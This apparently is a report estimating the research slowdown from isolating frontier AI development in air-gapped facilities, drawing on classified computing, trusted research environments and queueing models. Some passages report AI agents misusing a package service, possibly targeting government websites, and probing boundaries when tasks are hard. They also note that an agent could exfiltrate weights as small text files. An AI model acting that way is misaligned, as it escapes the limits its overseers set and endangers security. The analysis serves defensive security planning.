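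Customers there can use language models without importing the weights themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the service that brought that model to the top-secret cloud in January 2025, seven months after its public release. Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government version of a later model, took about two months to reach a secret region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) says that customers in that region can also build and run agents. Customers must still follow government rules to move their own files between classification levels, usually through the cross-domain systems described earlier.

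The US War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put their AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. Anthropic isn't among them because it fell out with the department over limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. That was more than six months after the department publicly broke with the company. Replacing a model on these networks is therefore possible but slow, although contracts and politics may have affected the timing as much as the technology did.

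One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, so an air gap doesn't explain the difference. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents, connect other programs to the model or use the model inside an email inbox. A sealed facility could offer all three on its own network, so a developer should check that its agents have good tools before blaming the air gap for slow work.

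OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* limits the company's classified work to cloud deployment and requires that its safety systems keep running and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. So even a company that only supplies a model wants some of its own people on the classified side.

These deployments show that a frontier model can run on a classified network and be useful there. They are much weaker evidence about automated AI research, because the customers mostly use a finished model for other work. There seems to be no public example of a developer training its next frontier model on such a network, or of agents doing most of the AI research there.

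### A civilian version for sensitive data

Hospitals and government departments often let approved researchers analyse their data in a trusted research environment, a locked-down set of computers from which the data can't be downloaded. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, publishes software called the Data Safe Haven for building these environments. The institute's records show new versions every few months, most recently 5.7.1 in February 2026.

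The Data Safe Haven puts each project in one of five tiers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers* sets out which packages each tier lets researchers get from PyPI and CRAN, the equivalent index for the statistics language R.

| Tier | Internet from inside | Python and R packages | Where researchers connect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Yes | Anything, straight from the internet | Anywhere, through a browser |
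| 2 | No | All of PyPI and CRAN, through a proxy or mirror | Approved networks |
| 3 | No | An agreed subset | Managed computers in controlled rooms |
| 4 | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

The table's scale resembles the choice between a full mirror and an approved subset, except that here the sensitivity of the data determines the choice. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Software approval policy*, staff vet Tier 3 packages to keep out malicious or unsound software. They install the most widely useful packages in advance, so many researchers never need to request one.

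Where possible, staff install a project's software while its machine still has internet access, before they add any sensitive data. The machine then goes into the isolated environment and can't come out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing security configuration* describes a kind of drop box for software that a researcher needs later. The researcher gets temporary permission to upload the software. Staff then withdraw the permission and review the upload, and the software goes in if it passes. Results leave through a folder that only a system manager can download from. Researchers at Tiers 2 and 3 can't copy and paste text to or from their own computers.

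The Data Safe Haven isn't air-gapped. Its researchers work over a remote desktop, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* makes an exception to the isolation rule for "indirect, read-only access to package repositories". If a proxy provides that access, it is a live network path to the outside. The firewall also lets the machines contact a few outside sites for software and virus updates. This may be reasonable for health records and approved researchers, but frontier model weights would presumably belong in Tier 4, and the institute has never run a project at that level.

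England's health service runs a larger environment of the same kind. Its published change log, the NHS's *Secure Data Environment roadmap*, lists among the changes for the last two months of 2025 that staff made one package available to one user. The team that checks outgoing results also gained a way to assign files to checkers in bulk. Adding packages and assigning files in bulk would both be routine at a sealed AI research facility, probably happening many times a day.

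### What auditors found

Official audits show that organisations don't always follow the rules for their own classified networks. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on five sites that kept missile-defence information on such networks. Some had not fixed known software flaws, including one public since 1990. Some failed to encrypt or monitor classified data on removable media, and some left server racks unlocked.

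Isolation may make old flaws more likely to persist, because every fix has to cross the boundary and staff may assume that no outsider can reach the machine. The agents inside a sealed facility could still exploit those flaws. If the developer automates the delivery of fixes, as Livermore has done with its package store, nobody has to remember to request them.

In 2006, police searching the home of a Los Alamos contract worker found classified documents, some of them on flash drives. The laboratory had banned copying files from classified machines this way, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that it hadn't disabled some of the ports people could have used to do it. A facility can remove or permanently block the ports before anyone starts work there, which is cheaper than searching everyone who leaves.

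### Is the cluster big enough?

El Capitan is big enough for most experiments. It could run nearly 700 copies of the 64-GPU optimiser experiment at once, and Venado could run 40. Training a frontier model is another matter. If each of El Capitan's processors managed 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure used earlier for a GPU, the whole machine would manage about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train:

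(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁷ seconds

That is more than 14 months, and newer models may well need more.

Larger classified clusters are coming. AWS plans up to 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity for the US government, more than 40 times the roughly 30 megawatts that El Capitan draws. Part of that capacity, though, will go to GovCloud, which serves government customers but isn't classified.

An air gap doesn't get much harder to maintain as the number of GPUs grows. One delivery can stock a mirror for 400,000 GPUs as easily as for 40,000, although the larger cluster needs more spare parts and more people to fit them. The precedent therefore applies to experiments. It is also encouraging for full-scale training, but apparently no developer has tried that behind an air gap.

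### Can the software keep up?

The way classified facilities handle packages would also work well for automated AI research. Livermore's researchers can usually have a new library by the next weekday morning, though a request made on Friday afternoon waits until Monday. An AI developer could copy the package store every night, or every hour. It would also have to decide whether to hold new packages for a week to guard against poisoned ones.

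The operating system is harder to keep current. AI researchers often want the newest GPUs and version of PyTorch, while El Capitan's operating system is based on a commercial version of Linux first released in 2019. Containers solve part of this problem because each one includes its own libraries, which can be much newer than the host system. They can't replace the GPU driver, which is part of the host system, so a facility that wants the latest GPU features has to test and install new drivers more often than a weapons laboratory would.

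### Many fast users

Livermore designed its transfer system for people. One of its connection methods allows 25 users at a time, and anyone who wants to send out a file has to find a reviewer and talk to them. A thousand agents would overwhelm both the connection and the review process. More servers would solve the connection problem but wouldn't speed up the reviewers, so Livermore's precedent for file transfers applies only if nearly all results stay inside.

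When a program starts on thousands of computers at once, every copy searches the shared disks for the same libraries, which can slow the disks down for everyone. The laboratory has already solved this problem with a tool called Spindle, which LeGendre and Bertsch describe. Spindle finds the libraries a program needs and puts copies on storage close to each computer. El Capitan is the first system to use it by default. Thousands of agents launching Python scripts would put a similar load on shared disks, and the same approach should work.

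Livermore's way of requesting packages is harder to adapt because it relies on a person who can use both networks, and an agent running on frontier weights can't use the unclassified one. A developer could instead run a weaker model outside the facility and have it try to install the software for every new AI paper with public code. Whatever it installed would go into the store and reach the agents inside by the next morning. This approach would miss some packages the agents needed, but the choice of packages would reveal nothing about their work.

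### Users who test the boundary

Classified computing helps least with users who look for a way out. A weapons laboratory investigates people before it gives them access, and they can go to prison for leaking secrets. Some still spy, but few users spend their working day trying to get around the controls. AI agents may try simply because a task is difficult, as OpenAI's did when they misused its package service in July 2026. In September the company disclosed that its models may also have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

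Controls that depend on a user's good behaviour therefore need replacing. Livermore's researchers vouch for their own incoming files, but a sealed facility can't let agents do the same. It also shouldn't give agents the Data Safe Haven's route to package repositories if that route runs through a proxy. Livermore's outgoing tape system would need a stricter limit, because its 3-terabyte capacity is enough for the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples. An agent could write the weights out as text in smaller files, and only the reviewers could stop it. A limit on total volume, such as RAND's 50 gigabytes a month, would block most of that transfer even if the reviewers missed it.

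The physical parts of classified computing carry over much better, because a one-way link works the same way whether people or agents are using the network. Better evidence about agents may also come soon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US weapons laboratories, plans two new supercomputers at Los Alamos for both simulation and AI agents, and expects to fully deploy them in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). One, Mission, is for classified work, so the laboratory will have to decide how much freedom to give agents on a network it built for people.

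## Estimating how much the separation slows research

At Livermore, a researcher who needs a new library can usually install it by the next weekday morning. A sealed AI facility could probably match that. A day's wait slows the research more if agents often need libraries the facility doesn't have, or if a lot of other work depends on the stalled task.

### A simple model

Suppose agents start 10,000 tasks a day and each task takes a quarter of a day. One task in a hundred needs something the facility lacks (a miss) and stops until the import station delivers it. The tasks form chains of 20, each needing the result of the one before, so a chain without misses takes five days. These figures are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published real ones for a sealed facility.

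The average delay that misses add to a chain is:

tasks in the chain × miss rate × wait per miss

A two-day wait adds 20 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.4 days, which makes the chain 8 per cent longer. A 14-day wait adds 2.8 days, or 56 per cent.

A similar formula gives the number of tasks stalled at any moment:

tasks started per day × miss rate × wait per miss

That comes to 200 tasks with a two-day wait and 1,400 with a 14-day wait. About 2,500 tasks are running at the same time.

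The percentage slowdown is the miss rate times the wait, divided by the time a task takes, which is a quarter of a day in the table. It doesn't depend on the length of the chain, because a chain twice as long has twice as many misses and twice as much work.

| Wait per miss | Slowdown if 0.1% of tasks miss | If 1% miss | If 5% miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 4% | 20% |
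| 2 days | 0.8% | 8% | 40% |
| 14 days | 5.6% | 56% | 280% |
| 28 days | 11% | 112% | 560% |

These figures are averages, and few chains take the average time. At a 1 per cent miss rate, about 82 per cent of chains have no miss and finish on time. Nearly all the others have one miss, so they take seven days instead of five with a two-day wait, and 19 days with a 14-day wait.

The average delay is longer when a decision depends on several chains. If a developer runs ten chains at once and needs all ten results before choosing its next model's design, the chance that none of them has a miss is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If each miss causes a two-day wait, the decision is delayed by at least 1.7 days on average, a slowdown of about 35 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a single chain.

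### Which change helps most

In the formula, halving the miss rate helps as much as halving the wait, but in practice it can help more because it also shortens the queue at the import station.

The assumed figures produce 100 misses a day. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to check, a standard queueing formula gives the average time a request spends at the station as one day divided by the station's spare daily capacity. A station that can check 101 requests a day has a spare capacity of one, so the average request takes a day. If better stocking cuts the misses to 90, the spare capacity rises to 11 and the average time falls to about two hours.

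With 120 misses a day, the same station's backlog would grow by 19 requests a day, and after a month a new request would wait nearly six days. Some requests will be for the same file, which reduces the load, but a developer should still build the station with plenty of spare capacity.

The same wait slows research by a larger proportion when agents are faster. If agents became four times as fast, the five-day chain would take a day and a quarter. A two-day wait would still add 0.4 days, but that would lengthen the chain by 32 per cent. An import station that is fast enough this year could therefore hold up research next year, even at the same speed.

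The formula also applies to other delays. Under the draft SL5 standard, code must be tested and signed before it can run beside the frontier weights. If two tasks in each chain of 20 run such code, and each waits half a day for approval, the chain takes a day longer. This 20 per cent slowdown is more than double the effect of the misses. A developer that does a lot of fine-tuning might gain more from faster testing than from a better mirror.

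### When other work hides the wait

An agent that needs something the facility doesn't have can save its work, release its GPUs and start another task. The interrupted chain of work still finishes late, but the facility gets almost as much done overall.

If stalled agents sat idle, the 2,500 agents would finish about 9,260 tasks a day with a two-day wait and only 6,410 with a 14-day wait. Switching stalled agents to other tasks brings both figures back to nearly 10,000, but the developer needs about 200 extra tasks ready for the two-day wait and 1,400 for the 14-day wait. A developer with thousands of ideas to test could supply either number.

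Switching to other experiments doesn't help when the next step depends on one particular answer. A developer choosing the design for a full-scale training run can do other experiments while it waits, but it can't start the run until it has that answer.

The model also fails when most tasks need the same missing item, because it treats misses as independent. For example, a facility might install new GPUs and discover that its software doesn't support them. Nearly every task would then stop at once, leaving the agents with little else to do. In a two-week stop, the facility would lose almost 4 per cent of the year's work. Testing new hardware on a connected machine first, as Livermore did with El Capitan, takes little effort by comparison.

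### How long approval takes

*The Disconnected Pipeline* (Ober, 2025), a practitioner's white paper on AI work in secure facilities, reports the longest waits. Getting a new library takes 30 seconds at a start-up, according to Ober, but can take three to four weeks in a classified environment because of manual review and transfer. The paper also puts the typical loss of development speed at 80 to 90 per cent. It gives no source for either figure, so both are best read as one practitioner's estimates.

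The two estimates are at least compatible. Losing 80 to 90 per cent of speed means work takes five to ten times as long. With quarter-day tasks and waits of three to four weeks, the model gives that slowdown if roughly 4 to 11 per cent of tasks have a miss. This is believable for a network with no mirror, where someone has to approve every file. At a 1 per cent miss rate, the same waits would only about double the time a chain of tasks takes.

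Ober also describes a defence laboratory where a one-way link sends in new packages and models every hour, so its developers are about an hour behind the public internet. At a 1 per cent miss rate, an hour's wait adds 12 minutes to the five-day chain. Most of the difference between an hour and four weeks is probably time that requests spend waiting for a person.

Livermore's published times are better evidence, because they come from the operator of a working classified network. Its next-weekday deliveries would slow the model's chain by about 4 per cent. But Livermore relies heavily on users it has vetted, so a developer that checks each package more carefully should expect to wait longer.

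Overlooked dependencies add to the wait. Ober notes that a standard AI environment contains more than 300 packages. If staff needed three two-day rounds to find all the dependencies, the slowdown would be 24 per cent.

Long waits can weaken security too. Ober reports that frustrated developers bring in unauthorised USB drives or edit code by hand to avoid needing a package.

The draft SL5 standard would hold all incoming material in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until automatic screening clears it. Thiergart and colleagues require people to review material that the screening flags or can't classify, though a developer with limited staff may review only a sample of it. Suppose the screening takes an hour and flags 5 per cent of requests, which then wait two days for a reviewer. The average wait is about three and a half hours, and research slows by just over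 half a per cent.

If a person had to review everything and each request waited two days, the slowdown would be 8 per cent, about 14 times as much. The draft isn't entirely clear about whether everything needs human review, because its overview describes it as a step for all external data. More review would also catch more attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a developer that relies on screening for speed accepts some risk of sabotage.

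### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public evidence of how tightening security affects research that is already running. OpenAI reports that it halted its frontier models' code execution in July, restored a limited, more secure version fairly quickly, and then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

The two-week halt OpenAI announced in August was its first pause in any AI development over safety, Fortune reports. A significant number of jobs remained on hold until staff could move them to the new environments, which they did first for safety and alignment research. The September incident stopped OpenAI's top training work for another 11 days, according to Constantin.

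The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year. If they had stopped all research, they would have slowed it about as much as the model's two-day wait does over a year. They stopped only part of it, and in August other models used most of the GPUs freed from Astra. However, some work stayed on hold for longer than the pauses.

It isn't possible to say how much of the "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported came from isolation. The company also used the August pause to expand its monitoring, and it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run.

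Much of the cost was probably a one-time conversion cost, because engineers had to change and test systems that researchers were already using. Testing the new boundary was probably a small part of the total. Constantin reports that OpenAI spent hundreds of billions of tokens having its own agents attack the boundary. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, a tiny fraction of the company's compute budget. Halted training and engineers' time must have cost far more. A developer that designs a new site for isolation could avoid much of the conversion cost, although it would still have to move its research there.

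The burdens that continue every year include the delay from misses and the wages of staff at the import station. Monitoring continues every year too, but a connected developer also has to do it. A developer with a fixed number of GPUs would get about 9 per cent less research done if monitoring had OpenAI's overhead of about 20 per cent and the monitored inference made up half of all research compute. On those assumptions, monitoring would reduce research output slightly more than an air gap with a two-day wait.

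### Preparing before the decision

The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of a decision to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the activation time at three to six months. Under this plan, a developer starts paying for buildings and hardware now but accepts slower research only once the threat seems to justify it.

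Some of the preparation takes years. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add secure buildings at short notice and must approach chip makers while new designs are still on paper. Developers also have a lot to change. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting developers' internal models, puts frontier companies' current security at roughly SL3.

In the model, a two-day wait sets research back by about 27 days a year. If research stopped during a six-month activation, the developer would lose more than six years' worth of those delays before the facility had done anything useful. Preparation therefore has to go well beyond construction, with the mirror and the import station working before activation so that teams can move in one at a time.

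The facility also has to be big enough for its workload when activation ends. If agent use kept doubling every month, as it recently did at OpenAI, 10,000 tasks a day would become 640,000 after six months, and 100 misses would become 6,400. An import station built for today's demand could be far too small.

A developer can rehearse the separation by giving a few teams only the stored packages and pages for a week and counting the misses. The Task Force's work may also provide better data. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, Thiergart's team is building prototype SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. If agents do real research in them, the team could measure the miss rate instead of assuming it.

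### Would developers refuse?

Some security practitioners expect developers to reject real isolation however well anyone prepares for it. In their experience, organisations ask for the highest level of protection, refuse to do what it requires, and then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

The model supports this prediction for a badly stocked facility. With a 1 per cent miss rate and four-week waits, chains would take more than twice as long on average, and no company in a close race would accept that. A slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent is much easier to accept, and OpenAI may already be accepting a larger one from monitoring.

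OpenAI's record partly supports both sides. The company halted important training twice and took its agents off the live web, which is more than a sceptic might have predicted. But it also kept some outside connections, so a sceptic could fairly call the result a weaker substitute.

The model also leaves out some of the reasons people might refuse. It measures only the delay to agents' tasks, not the effect on researchers, who would lose remote access and have to work in secure rooms. A company that could accept an 8 per cent delay might still worry that its best people would leave for a rival.

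### What a connected rival would gain

Developers also worry that a rival that stays connected would pull ahead. RAND examined seven US security compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm US competitiveness.

How far a rival gets ahead depends on how long the isolated developer waits for files to be approved. If two developers start at the same point and only one is isolated, an 8 per cent slowdown leaves the isolated developer 27 days behind after a year. A one-day wait would leave it 14 days behind, and a 14-day wait would leave it 131 days behind. The objection is therefore serious for a facility with slow approvals, but much weaker for one that is well stocked and clears most files automatically.

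The developer also has to weigh the delay against the risk of theft. Suppose it is six months ahead of a foreign competitor, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Isolation that delays research by 27 days a year is worthwhile if it lowers that year's chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. If the delay is 131 days, isolation would have to lower the chance by more than 70 points. Anyone who thinks a top-priority state operation would succeed anyway will doubt that isolation can lower the chance by even 15 points. This comparison considers only the lead, though, and a government might care more about what a thief could do with the model.

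OpenAI has already held back when its main rival did not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. But less than two months later, Anthropic took its internal evaluations off the live internet. Rivals may therefore not stay fully connected for long, particularly if they have similar incidents.

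If every leading developer accepted the same delay, none would lose ground to the others. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. The first check OpenAI proposes is how well people can monitor a model. A developer could pass it while connected to the internet, so it wouldn't remove the disadvantage of being the only developer with an air gap.
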